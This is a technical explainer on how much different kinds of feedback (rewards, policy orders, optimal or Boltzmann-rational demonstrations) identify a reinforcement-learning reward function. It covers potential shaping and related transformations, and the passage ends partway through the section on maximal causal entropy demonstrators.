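# What different kinds of data reveal about a reward function: the full reward, the order of policies, or only the optimal policies

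## What does it mean for data to identify a reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns to act so as to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function scores every step the agent takes. This function is easy to write for a board game, where a win earns a point and a loss earns nothing. Nobody knows how to write one for driving courteously or summarising a document well, and an agent that optimises a slightly wrong reward function can learn to do the wrong thing. Reward learning methods instead infer the reward function from data that people provide by demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts at it, or scoring each attempt.

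Two different reward functions can lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, and then no number of demonstrations will tell them apart. Statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when even infinite, error-free data would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. The size of that set depends on the kind of data. Some data determine the reward function almost completely, while other data determine only how it ranks different behaviours, or only which behaviour is best.

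The ambiguity has been known since the field began. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit him with observing that the problem has no unique answer even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal, for rewards that depend only on the current state. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, since it makes every behaviour optimal.

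Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning, and ambiguity matters differently for each. The first was to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations, for which any reward function that produces the right behaviour will do. The second was to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and a reward function can be wrong about that even if it predicts the behaviour correctly. Skalse's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction and is mainly concerned with the second kind of use.

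Most work after 2000 treated one kind of data at a time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) puts many kinds into one framework so that they can be compared.

### The decision problem

The agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution τ(s, a) that does not depend on earlier states or actions. The starting state is drawn from another distribution, μ₀. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from s to s′ under action a. The discount γ is a number strictly between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

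A policy π is a rule for acting. For every state it gives the probability of each action. A trajectory is an infinite run of transitions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. From these ingredients come five quantities that recur in nearly every result about reward learning:

- The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …
- The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π.
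- The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes a in s and follows π from then on. It equals the expectation of R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) over the next state s′.
- The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) measures how much better a is than what π does on average in s.
- The expected return J(π) is the average of V^π(s₀) over the starting states. It boils a whole policy down to one number.

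Because J gives each policy a number, it ranks them all. This ranking, called the policy order, is a total preorder, which means any two policies can be compared, ties may occur, and the comparisons are transitive.

The optimal policies are the highest in the order, but the two works by Skalse define them slightly differently. In the 2023 paper, a policy is optimal if it maximises J. In the thesis, it must also take only optimal actions in every state, which excludes policies that maximise J but would take suboptimal actions in states they never reach. This report uses the stricter definition from here on. There can be several optimal policies, but they all share the same value function, Q-function and advantage function, written V⋆, Q⋆ and A⋆.

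### An example with four outcomes

A very small environment can show most of what can go wrong. The agent begins in a start state with three actions. "Risky" leads to state h or state l, with probability 1/2 each. "Safe" leads to m, and "wait" leads to w. The true reward is 10 for reaching h, 0 for l, 4 for m and 1 for w. All four states are terminal, which by convention means that the agent stays there whatever it does and earns zero from then on. The return of every trajectory is therefore the reward for its first step, whatever the discount.

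The expected rewards are 5 for "risky", 4 for "safe" and 1 for "wait". "Risky" is therefore the optimal action, V⋆ at the start is 5, and the optimal advantages of the three actions are 0, −1 and −4. A policy that takes them with probabilities p, q and r has J = 5p + 4q + r.

Even in this small environment, R has 75 entries, one for each combination of five states, three actions and five next states. Twelve of them belong to the terminal states' loops and are zero by convention, and four are the rewards just listed. The remaining 59 are for transitions that cannot happen, such as reaching m by taking "risky". Observing or rating behavior in this environment reveals nothing about those 59 entries.

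### Data as a function of the reward

Skalse and colleagues model a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If the true reward function is R, the learner receives f(R). This output can be any kind of object, such as an optimal policy for demonstrations by a perfect expert, or a table of returns for ratings.

The data can also be noisy, because f(R) may be a probability distribution. Suppose a person who compares two attempts picks the better one four times out of five. With a handful of answers, the learner can only estimate that frequency roughly, but with unlimited answers it knows the frequency exactly, as part of f(R). What f(R) leaves open is therefore the uncertainty that remains when there is no sampling error. The model also assumes that the learner has the right f, and so knows both the environment and how people produce the data. Real people rarely behave exactly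 as the assumed f describes, and real data sets are finite, but we can set both complications aside until the ideal case is clear.

Skalse and colleagues expect a reasonable learning algorithm to converge to some reward function R′ that fits the data, meaning f(R′) = f(R). They group two reward functions R₁ and R₂ together whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), and call the resulting division of all reward functions the invariance partition of f. The group containing the true reward function is exactly the set of candidates that unlimited data cannot rule out. Every member of this group fits the data perfectly, so the algorithm's design determines which one it converges to. A data source fully identifies the reward function only if each group has a single member.

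Three rivals to the true reward function of the example show how the groups change with the source.

| Reward function | h | l | m | w | Expected reward of risky, safe, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True R | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Rival 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Rival 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Rival 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3, 4, 1 |

A source that reports the return of every outcome distinguishes all four functions. A source that reports only the policy order cannot distinguish the true R from Rival 1, because J is the same under both for every policy. It can distinguish R from Rival 2, even though both rank "risky" above "safe" and "safe" above "wait", because the policy order also covers policies that mix actions. Tossing a coin between "risky" and "wait" has an expected return of 3 under either function. That is worse than "safe" under R, where "safe" returns 4, and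 better than "safe" under Rival 2, where it returns 2.

If the source reveals only the optimal policy, the group also includes Rival 2, because "risky" is still its best action. Rival 3 is still excluded because its best action is "safe".

When many reward functions fit the same data, Skalse and colleagues write, researchers have usually added assumptions until only one remains. Their own work follows a different tradition, from econometrics. Charles Manski's 2003 book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, as Skalse summarises it, is about quantities that even unlimited data can only narrow to a region, and how that region changes with the assumptions. With this approach, practitioners can see what their data establish without adding an assumption that makes the answer unique but may be false.

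Skalse points out that observed behaviour usually gives dependencies between the rewards of different transitions, but no bound on the reward of an individual transition. In the example, a learner who knows that "risky" is worth 5 on average knows only that the rewards of h and l add up to 10, so the reward of h could be 6 or a million. If the unknown were a single number, its region might be an interval, and a researcher could report an upper and a lower bound.

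### What a use requires

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the learned reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues include the use in the same framework by treating it as a function of the reward. For example, let u be the function that takes a reward function and returns its set of optimal policies. A designer who wants only that set loses nothing by working with a wrong R′, as long as u(R′) = u(R). So u has its own invariance partition, which groups together reward functions that are interchangeable for that purpose.

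The data then suffice for the use if every group of the source fits inside a group of the use, meaning that f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies u(R₁) = u(R₂) for all R₁ and R₂. Mathematicians say that the partition of f refines the partition of u. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ u and say that f is no more ambiguous than u. If f ≤ u but not u ≤ f, then f is strictly less ambiguous than u.

If f and g are both data sources, f ≤ g means that f carries at least as much information about the reward as g. If f is a data source and g is a use, it means that any ambiguity f leaves about the reward doesn't matter for g. Some pairs can't be ordered in either direction. For example, a source that rates only the outcome m and a source that rates only w each lack information that the other provides.

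In the example, a learner that has seen only optimal behaviour may settle on Rival 2. This does no harm if its agent then takes "risky". But suppose training has produced two policies, one that always plays safe and one that tosses a coin between "risky" and "wait", and the designer uses the learned reward to choose between them. Rival 2 ranks the coin toss higher, so the agent's expected true reward is 3 when it could have been 4. Skalse and colleagues raise the general concern that reinforcement learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to require data that identify the whole policy order.

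*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed aligning AI agents with their users by training a reward model on user feedback and then training the agent on that model. The paper listed many forms of feedback, including demonstrations, scores and preferences between trajectories, and called it an open research question which form, or combination of forms, works well in which domain. Skalse and colleagues present their ordering of sources as an answer to that question.

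This answer is partial because the ordering accounts for the information in each source but not for what the feedback costs or how well people give it. Leike and colleagues themselves note that demonstrations require a user who already knows roughly how to do the task well, which can rule out this kind of feedback however informative it is.

Leike and colleagues also claimed in the 2018 agenda that, with infinite data from the right distribution and a large enough model, one can learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table. Whether this is true depends on the kind of data and on what "correct" means. It is true if the data are the rewards themselves. If the data are optimal behaviour and "correct" means equal to the true R, the four-outcome example shows that it is false, because no amount of optimal behaviour there rules out Rival 1 or Rival 2. If "correct" only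 means good enough for the agent to behave as the user intends, the claim may well hold, but somebody has to check it for each source of data and each use.

### What processing cannot restore

Much of that checking relies on one proposition. If a function k computes g from f, so that g(R) = k(f(R)) for every R, then f ≤ g, which means that g is at least as ambiguous as f.

If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then k(f(R₁)) = k(f(R₂)). Since g(R) = k(f(R)), this means g(R₁) = g(R₂).

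The converse also holds. If f ≤ g, then all reward functions compatible with the data f(R) give the same value of g, so one can compute g from any of them, though the computation may be impractical.

The proposition often makes it unnecessary to examine data sources one by one, because the relation is transitive: if f ≤ g and g ≤ u, then f ≤ u. Suppose f is too ambiguous for some use u, and g is computable from f. Then g is also too ambiguous, because g ≤ u would imply f ≤ u. In the example, Q⋆ is the same under the true R and Rival 1, since both give the three actions values of 5, 4 and 1. Optimal policies are computable from Q⋆, and so are some standard models of an imperfect expert, who chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. Therefore, none of these sources can separate R from Rival 1.

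### Describing a group by its transformations

Invariance partitions are awkward to write down because each group is usually infinite, so Skalse and colleagues describe them by the changes that keep a reward function in its group. A reward transformation is a map t from reward functions to reward functions. A source f determines R up to a set T of transformations if, for all R₁ and R₂, f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when some t in T turns R₁ into R₂.

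"Exactly" means that no transformation in T changes the data and that T connects every pair of reward functions that produce the same data. Proving the first condition shows that some ambiguity exists, and proving the second as well shows its full extent.

For a source that reports the expected reward of each action in the example, T contains every change that adds some number c to the reward of h, subtracts c from the reward of l, and possibly changes the rewards of the 59 impossible transitions in any way. With c = −4, the true R becomes Rival 1. Often the description needs two sets, and "up to T₁ and T₂" means up to any combination of changes from either set.

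Writing the results this way makes sources easy to compare. If f determines R up to T₁, g determines R up to T₂, and every transformation in T₁ is also in T₂, then f is no more ambiguous than g.

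## When do two reward functions count as the same?

Suppose the true reward function is R₁ and a learner returns R₂. The strictest test of success requires both functions to give every transition the same reward. A weaker test requires them to order all policies the same way by expected return, so that J₁(π) > J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) > J₂(π′). The weakest test requires only that they have the same set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the relation "same policy order" ORD and "same optimal policies" OPT. Both relations are defined for one environment, with its own transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount, so rewards that match in one environment may not match in another.

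Equal reward functions give every policy the same J, so they order policies the same way. Two reward functions that order policies the same way also have the same optimal policies, if "optimal" just means maximising J. The stricter definition also requires a policy to act optimally in states it never visits. Under that definition, we need a theorem from later in this section to show that the same order implies the same optimal policies.

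The order of policies does not determine the full reward, and the optimal policies do not determine the order. In the example with four outcomes, Rival 1 differs from the true R but gives the same policy order, and Rival 2 has the same optimal policy as R but a different order.

ORD divides reward functions into far more classes than OPT does. A set of optimal policies is determined by which actions are optimal in each state, and at least one must be. Skalse and Abate count (2^|A| − 1)^|S| such sets, a finite number, and note that there are uncountably many policy orders. In the example, every action is equally good in a terminal state, so only the start state matters and there are seven possible sets of optimal policies, one for each non-empty subset of "risky", "safe" and "wait".

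### The transformations

**Potential shaping** picks a function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero at terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Skalse and colleagues credit them with proving that it preserves the set of optimal policies in every MDP.

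Potential shaping preserves the order of policies because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The step from s₀ to s₁ adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁). After n steps only γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term goes to zero as n grows. The return of a whole trajectory therefore falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. V^π(s) and Q^π(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. J falls by the average of Φ over the starting states, which is the same for every policy.

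In the example, let Φ(start) = 1. All four outcomes are terminal, so Φ is zero there and the reward for each step out of the start state falls by 1. The rewards for h, l, m and w become 9, −1, 3 and 0, and every return is lower by 1.

A one-step example is too short to show the shaping terms cancel. Suppose instead that w is not terminal, and that the agent moves from it to a terminal state for a reward of 0. Shaping with Φ(w) = 5, and Φ = 0 elsewhere, raises the reward for reaching w from 1 to 1 + 5γ and lowers the reward for leaving it from 0 to −5. The second reward is discounted by γ, so the return is (1 + 5γ) − 5γ = 1, the same as without shaping.

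A potential is k-initial if it equals k at every initial state. The change at w is shaping with a zero-initial potential, so every trajectory from an initial state keeps the same return.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, as long as there are no terminal states. If there are, Φ has to be zero on them and the equivalence no longer holds. A bonus on every step before the end rewards the agent for taking longer and can change which policy is best.

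**S′-redistribution** is any change to the reward function that keeps the expected reward of every state-action pair the same under the given dynamics. For example, changing h and l from 10 and 0 to 8 and 2 qualifies because the expected reward of "risky" is still 5. These changes leave Q^π the same for every policy π, since the reward appears in the Bellman equation for Q^π only through its expectation over s′. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions, because they have probability zero and don't affect the expectation.

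**Positive linear scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. For example, doubling the rewards gives 20, 0, 8 and 2. This also doubles J for every policy, so all comparisons between policies stay the same.

A **mask** lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions and keeps it fixed elsewhere. Its effect depends on the set. A mask of impossible transitions is a special case of S′-redistribution, but a mask of unreachable transitions can change the reward in ways S′-redistribution cannot. For instance, we could add a vault to the example, a state where the agent could take valuables but which no action ever leads to. Leaving the vault with the valuables is technically a possible transition, because it would happen if the agent were there. It is still unreachable from the start, so its reward affects no policy's J.

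A **zero-preserving monotonic transformation** preserves the ranking of transition rewards and maps zero, and only zero, to zero. It can still change which action is optimal. Suppose the 59 impossible transitions have reward zero, and h is lowered from 10 to 7. The ranking is still h, m, w, l, and the zeros are still zeros, but "risky" is now worth 3.5, less than the 4 for "safe", so it is no longer optimal. The ranking of individual rewards doesn't show how much better h is than m, which matters when an agent trying for h might land in l instead.

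An **optimality-preserving transformation** is any change to the reward function that keeps the set of optimal actions the same in every state. These transformations include potential shaping, S′-redistribution, positive scaling and many other changes.

| Change to the true R | h | l | m | w | Risky, safe, wait | Same order? | Same optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping, Φ(start) = 1 | 9 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4, 3, 0 | yes | yes |
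| S′-redistribution | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5, 4, 1 | yes | yes |
| Positive scaling by 2 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10, 8, 2 | yes | yes |
| Mask of impossible transitions | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5, 4, 1 | yes | yes |
| Another optimality-preserving change | 10 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 5, −2, 3 | no | yes |
| Zero-preserving monotonic change | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3.5, 4, 1 | no | no |

### When two rewards share a policy order

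Skalse and colleagues left the policy order to future work. Skalse and Abate then showed that two reward functions have the same policy order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive linear scaling turns one into the other.

In the example, S′-redistribution does not change the expected rewards 5, 4 and 1, shaping adds the same number to all three, and scaling multiplies all three by the same positive number. None of these transformations changes where "safe" lies between "wait" and "risky", which is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or three quarters of the way up. The ranking of the three actions and this fraction determine the whole policy order.

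A ranking of the actions does not determine the fraction. Under the true R it is 3/4, so a policy that takes "risky" with probability 3/4 and "wait" with probability 1/4 is exactly as good as "safe". Under Rival 2 the three actions rank the same way but the fraction is only 1/4, so a coin toss between "risky" and "wait" beats "safe". Comparing only the three policies that never randomise cannot distinguish Rival 2 from the true R.

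It is easy to check that the three transformations preserve the order. The harder half of the proof is that nothing else does.

Skalse and Abate begin by splitting J into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the reward. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. Researchers call this collection of numbers the occupancy measure of π. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward of taking a in s. Then

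J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. J is therefore linear in the visit counts d_π. Two reward functions have the same r exactly when they differ by S′-redistribution.

The next step is that if R₁ and R₂ have the same order, then J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some a > 0 and some b. Skalse and Abate assert this from linearity without working it out, but the argument is short. Take a best policy and a worst policy under R₁. Any other policy π has a J₁ that lies some fraction λ of the way from worst to best. Now average the visit counts of the best and worst policies with weights λ and 1 − λ. In a finite MDP some policy has exactly these averaged counts, and it ties with π under R₁. Since the orders agree, it ties with π under R₂ as well, so J₂(π) also lies the fraction λ of the way from J₂ of the worst policy to J₂ of the best. That makes J₂ a rising straight-line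 function of J₁. (If all policies tie under R₁, they all tie under R₂, and the claim is trivial.)

Scaling R₁ by a and then shaping it with a potential of −b at the initial states turns J₁ into J₂. Skalse and Abate complete the proof by counting dimensions to show that two reward functions with identical J differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

Let δ be the difference between the two expected-reward vectors. It has |S||A| entries, and its dot product with the visit counts of every policy is zero. The possible values of δ therefore form a space whose dimension is |S||A| minus the dimension of the span of the visit counts. A policy has |A| − 1 free probabilities in each state. If it visits every state, its visit counts determine these probabilities, because dividing d_π(s, a) by the total count for s gives the probability of a in s. The visit counts thus vary in |S|(|A| − 1) independent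 directions. They also sum to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the flat space that contains them misses the origin, and their span has one more dimension. This leaves |S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) − 1 = |S| − 1 dimensions for δ.

Shaping with a potential Φ doesn't change J if Φ averages to zero over the starting states. These potentials form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions, the same number as the space of allowed δ. Every such shaping is an allowed δ, so the two spaces are the same. Potential shaping therefore accounts for the whole difference in expected rewards, and S′-redistribution accounts for any remaining difference in the rewards of individual transitions.

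The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. If some states were unreachable, the list would also need a mask of unreachable transitions, although Skalse notes that one can delete those states from the model instead. Skalse and Abate state that the discount γ can equal 1, but the proof uses the sum 1/(1 − γ), which requires γ < 1.

The theorem also implies that the optimal actions stay the same in every state, including states that a given optimal policy never visits. The optimal actions are those with A⋆ = 0, where A⋆ is the optimal advantage. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave A⋆ unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a positive constant.

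### When two rewards share their optimal policies

The exact condition for OPT comes from the Bellman optimality equation. The optimal value function is the only function that satisfies

V⋆(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, S′) + γV⋆(S′)]

in every state, where S′ is the random next state. The actions that attain the maximum are the optimal ones.

Write O(s) for the set of actions that are optimal in s under R₁. Skalse and colleagues show that R₂ has the same optimal actions exactly when there is some function Ψ of states such that

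E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a, with equality if and only if a is in O(s).

Suppose R₂ has the optimal actions O(s). Then its optimal value function satisfies the condition as Ψ, because an optimal action attains the maximum and any other action falls short. Conversely, suppose some Ψ satisfies the condition. O(s) is never empty, so in every state at least one action makes the left-hand side equal to Ψ(s), and no action makes it larger. Ψ(s) is therefore the maximum of the left-hand side over actions, so Ψ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R₂. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, and the actions with equality are its optimal actions.

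The condition also gives a way to build every reward function in the class. For any choice of Ψ, each action in O(s) gets an expected reward of exactly Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)], and every other action gets any lower value. In the example, Ψ must be zero at the terminal states, so "risky" is now worth Ψ(start), and "safe" and "wait" can be worth anything less. Their order can even reverse, as it does in the table.

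The words "if and only if" exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, because it makes "safe" and "wait" optimal as well as "risky". Ng and Russell's larger set includes it, because they required only that a given policy be optimal, even if other policies are too.

The difference in size between the two classes is visible if we plot the expected rewards of the three actions as a point in three-dimensional space. The points with the same policy order as (5, 4, 1) form a half-plane, because the only changes that preserve the order are multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. The points with the same optimal policy fill the solid region where the first coordinate is largest. A small error in the learned reward will therefore usually leave the optimal policy unchanged but almost always change the policy order, if only slightly.

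### Orders on other things

A reward function induces several total preorders that are easy to confuse. Besides ordering policies, it ranks trajectory fragments and complete trajectories from an initial state by their return, and lotteries over those complete trajectories by their expected return. A lottery here is any probability distribution over possible trajectories, even if no policy could produce it.

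Changes to the example show how the four differ. The last row adds a second start state with the same actions and outcomes, and a coin toss decides where the agent begins.

| Change | Fragments | Trajectories | Lotteries | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h from 10 to 7 | same | same | different | different |
| h and l to 8 and 2 | different | different | different | same |
| Shaping, Φ(start) = 1 | different | same | same | same |
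| Shaping, Φ = 1 at one start and 0 at the other | different | different | different | same |

Lowering h to 7 leaves it the best single outcome, so the order of trajectories stays the same. The order of policies changes, because the preference between "m for certain" and "h or l on a coin toss" reverses. Changing h and l to 8 and 2 instead makes ending in l better than ending in w, when it used to be worse, so the order of trajectories changes. The order of policies stays the same, because no policy can guarantee ending in l. Each order therefore contains information that the other lacks.

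The order on lotteries over trajectories contains both the order on trajectories and the order on policies. A single trajectory is a lottery that yields that trajectory with certainty, and each policy produces a lottery over trajectories. The environment's randomness limits which lotteries policies can produce, which is why S′-redistribution can change the order on lotteries but not the order on policies.

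The same restriction explains the last row. A coin toss picks the start whatever the policy, so subtracting 1 from returns at one start lowers every policy's expected return by 1/2 and leaves their order unchanged. But a lottery can put all its weight on one start. Two trajectories that reach m from different starts both returned 4 before the subtraction and return 3 and 4 after it. Only k-initial shaping, which subtracts the same amount at every start, preserves such comparisons.

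Even k-initial shaping can change the order on fragments, because they include the empty fragment, which has a return of zero under any reward function. Before the shaping, reaching w has a return of 1 and ranks above the empty fragment. Afterwards it has a return of 0 and the two tie. The other three orders have no such fixed zero point.

Because a trajectory is a limit of longer and longer fragments, the order on fragments settles the order on trajectories, except for some ties. Skalse and colleagues argue in a remark that it settles ties too, since one trajectory ranks no higher than another if and only if the same holds for their first n steps, for infinitely many n. A counterexample is a choice, with γ = 1/2, between a single reward of 1 and a loop that gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. Both trajectories return 1, but every finite fragment of the loop returns less than 1,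 so the order on fragments always ranks the single reward higher. Raising that reward to 2 changes no comparison between fragments, yet it breaks the tie between the trajectories. The exception requires two returns that become equal only in the limit, so the remark's method still ranks trajectories correctly whenever their returns differ.

### If rewards depend on less

Many researchers work with rewards that depend only on the state and action, or only on the state. Any R(s, a, s′) has a state-action counterpart, R(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′)], with the same J and the same Q-functions. In the example, its values are 5, 4 and 1. Skalse points out that the two functions are equivalent only for one set of transition probabilities. If "risky" led to h nine times out of ten, the counterpart's value for "risky" would have to be 9.

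On this smaller domain, the true R and Rival 1 are the same function, and S′-redistribution alone no longer changes anything. But the three standards of sameness remain distinct. Shaping still turns 5, 4, 1 into 4, 3, 0, which is a different reward function with the same policy order.

How much shaping survives is a subtler matter. Skalse and colleagues observe that the smaller domain rules out some potentials in most environments, because γΦ(s′) brings the next state back in. Skalse and Abate show that the restriction disappears once shaping and S′-redistribution work together. Suppose h is not terminal and Φ(h) = 2, with Φ zero elsewhere. Shaping alone adds 2γ to "risky" when it leads to h and nothing when it leads to l, which is not a function of state and action. S′-redistribution can then even this out, so that "risky" gains γ in both cases. In general every potential remains available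 in the form

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s),

and two rewards on this domain have the same policy order exactly when they differ by a change of this form and positive scaling.

Rewards that depend only on the state can't express the example as it stands, because all three actions start in the same state and would have to give the same reward. The usual remedy is to add states. A new terminal state follows h, l, m and w, and each of these four gives its reward when the agent leaves it, one step later than before. The rewards must then be 10/γ, 0, 4/γ and 1/γ, respectively, to offset the extra discounting.

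This restores both the example and its ambiguity. A reward of 6/γ in h and 4/γ in l gives every policy the same J as a reward of 10/γ in h and 0 in l. This is Rival 1 again, on a domain where S′-redistribution alone can do nothing. The change this time combines shaping, using Φ(h) = 4/γ and Φ(l) = −4/γ, with an S′-redistribution that cancels the shaping's effect on transitions into h and l.

A smaller domain therefore removes ambiguity only if the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that choosing a smaller domain often makes little difference to someone who designs a task, because they can add whatever states they need. But a learner may have no data about those extra states, so for the learner the choice becomes an assumption about what people want, which may be false.

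Rewards can also be random, in which case the reward function gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number R(s, a, s′). Expected return depends only on the means of these distributions, so two such functions count as the same under both ORD and OPT whenever their means agree for every transition. A designer who cares about risk as well as average return would need a stricter standard than either.

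## What do demonstrations and observed policies reveal?

A demonstration shows the learner actions but no rewards. To infer a reward function from the actions, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses them. Three models are common in inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrator may act optimally. They may be Boltzmann-rational, which means they make mistakes, but make worse mistakes less often. Or they may follow the maximal causal entropy (MCE) policy, which gives up some expected return to act more randomly. We first assume that the learner sees the whole policy, including the exact probability of every action in every state.

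### Optimal demonstrators

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines R up to optimality-preserving transformations, provided that it takes every optimal action with positive probability. The actions that such a policy takes in a state s are exactly the optimal ones, O(s), so observing the policy is equivalent to observing O(s) for every state. Two reward functions share these sets if and only if an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other.

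In the four-outcome example, the demonstrator always takes "risky", which tells the learner only that the other two actions are worth less.

Without the proviso, an action that the demonstrator never takes might still be optimal, so the learner could conclude only that "safe" is no better than "risky". The demonstrations would then again be consistent with the zero reward, the degenerate solution described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

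The framework of groups also fails without the proviso. The zero reward fits both a demonstrator who always takes "risky" and one who always takes "safe". If fitting the same demonstrations put two reward functions in the same group, both demonstrators' true reward functions would share a group with the zero reward, and therefore with each other. But each of them makes a different action the only optimal one.

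*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three ambiguities: constant rewards, rescaled rewards, and quite different rewards with the same optimal behaviour. Assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action resolves only the first.

The assumption is strong, but wrongly making it does little harm to an agent trained on the learned reward. Suppose "safe" were also worth 5 and the demonstrator always took "risky" out of habit. The learner would wrongly infer that "safe" is worse, and the agent would take "risky", which is still optimal. Skalse and colleagues note that the learned reward never makes a suboptimal action optimal, so this holds in general. The mistake matters more to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator values.

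The theorem also requires that the policy depend on the reward only through the sets of optimal actions. Otherwise, a demonstrator with two equally good actions could encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of taking one of them.

### Boltzmann-rational demonstrators

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(βA⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA⋆(s, b)),

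where the sum runs over all actions b. The number β is positive and measures how reliable the demonstrator is. If it is close to zero, they choose almost at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose an optimal action.

The optimal advantages in the example are 0 for "risky", −1 for "safe" and −4 for "wait". With β = 1, their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.018, which add up to 1.386. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

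A learner who knows β can reverse the calculation. The total cancels in the ratio of two actions' probabilities, so the natural logarithm of the ratio is β times the difference in their advantages. To four decimal places, the probabilities are 0.7214 for "risky", 0.2654 for "safe" and 0.0132 for "wait". The logarithm of 0.7214/0.2654 is 1 and that of 0.7214/0.0132 is 4. Since β is 1 here, the advantage of "safe" is 1 lower than that of "risky", and the advantage of "wait" is 4 lower.

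This works in every state. The most probable action a⋆ is optimal and so has an advantage of zero, which gives

A⋆(s, a) = (1/β) · [log π(a | s) − log π(a⋆ | s)].

The policy and the optimal advantages can therefore be computed from each other, so they contain the same information about the reward. The remaining question is which reward functions have the same optimal advantages.

Suppose R₁ and R₂ do. Let Φ(s) be the optimal value of s under R₁ minus its optimal value under R₂, and shape R₁ with Φ. Shaping lowers the optimal value of every state by Φ(s), which brings it to the value under R₂, and leaves the advantages as they were. Since Q⋆ = V⋆ + A⋆, the shaped R₁ and R₂ now have the same Q⋆. The Bellman equation then fixes the expected reward of every state-action pair, because

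r(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γE[V⋆(S′)].

The shaped R₁ and R₂ therefore differ at most by S′-redistribution. Neither shaping nor S′-redistribution changes A⋆, so the converse holds. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines R up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same for a demonstrator who judges each action by how well things would go if some fixed policy, rather than the best one, took over after the first step. The learner has to know that policy. It then recovers the advantages by using the fact that they average to zero under the policy, instead of the fact that the largest advantage is zero.

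If the learner does not know β, it cannot recover the scale of the reward, because doubling R and halving β leaves βA⋆ and the policy unchanged. In the example, the learner would know only that the gap between "risky" and "wait" is four times the gap between "risky" and "safe". The learner can therefore determine the reward only up to positive scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution. When every state is reachable, these are exactly the changes that preserve the order of policies, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with unknown β reveals only that order.

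### Maximal causal entropy demonstrators

The MCE policy maximises expected return plus 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step, where entropy measures how random a choice is. Its action probabilities come from "soft" versions of the usual value functions:

- Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV_soft(S′)]
- V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s, b))
- π(a | s) = exp(β · [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

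V_soft replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It exceeds the largest Q_soft in the state by at most (log |A|)/β, a bound it reaches when all actions are equally good.

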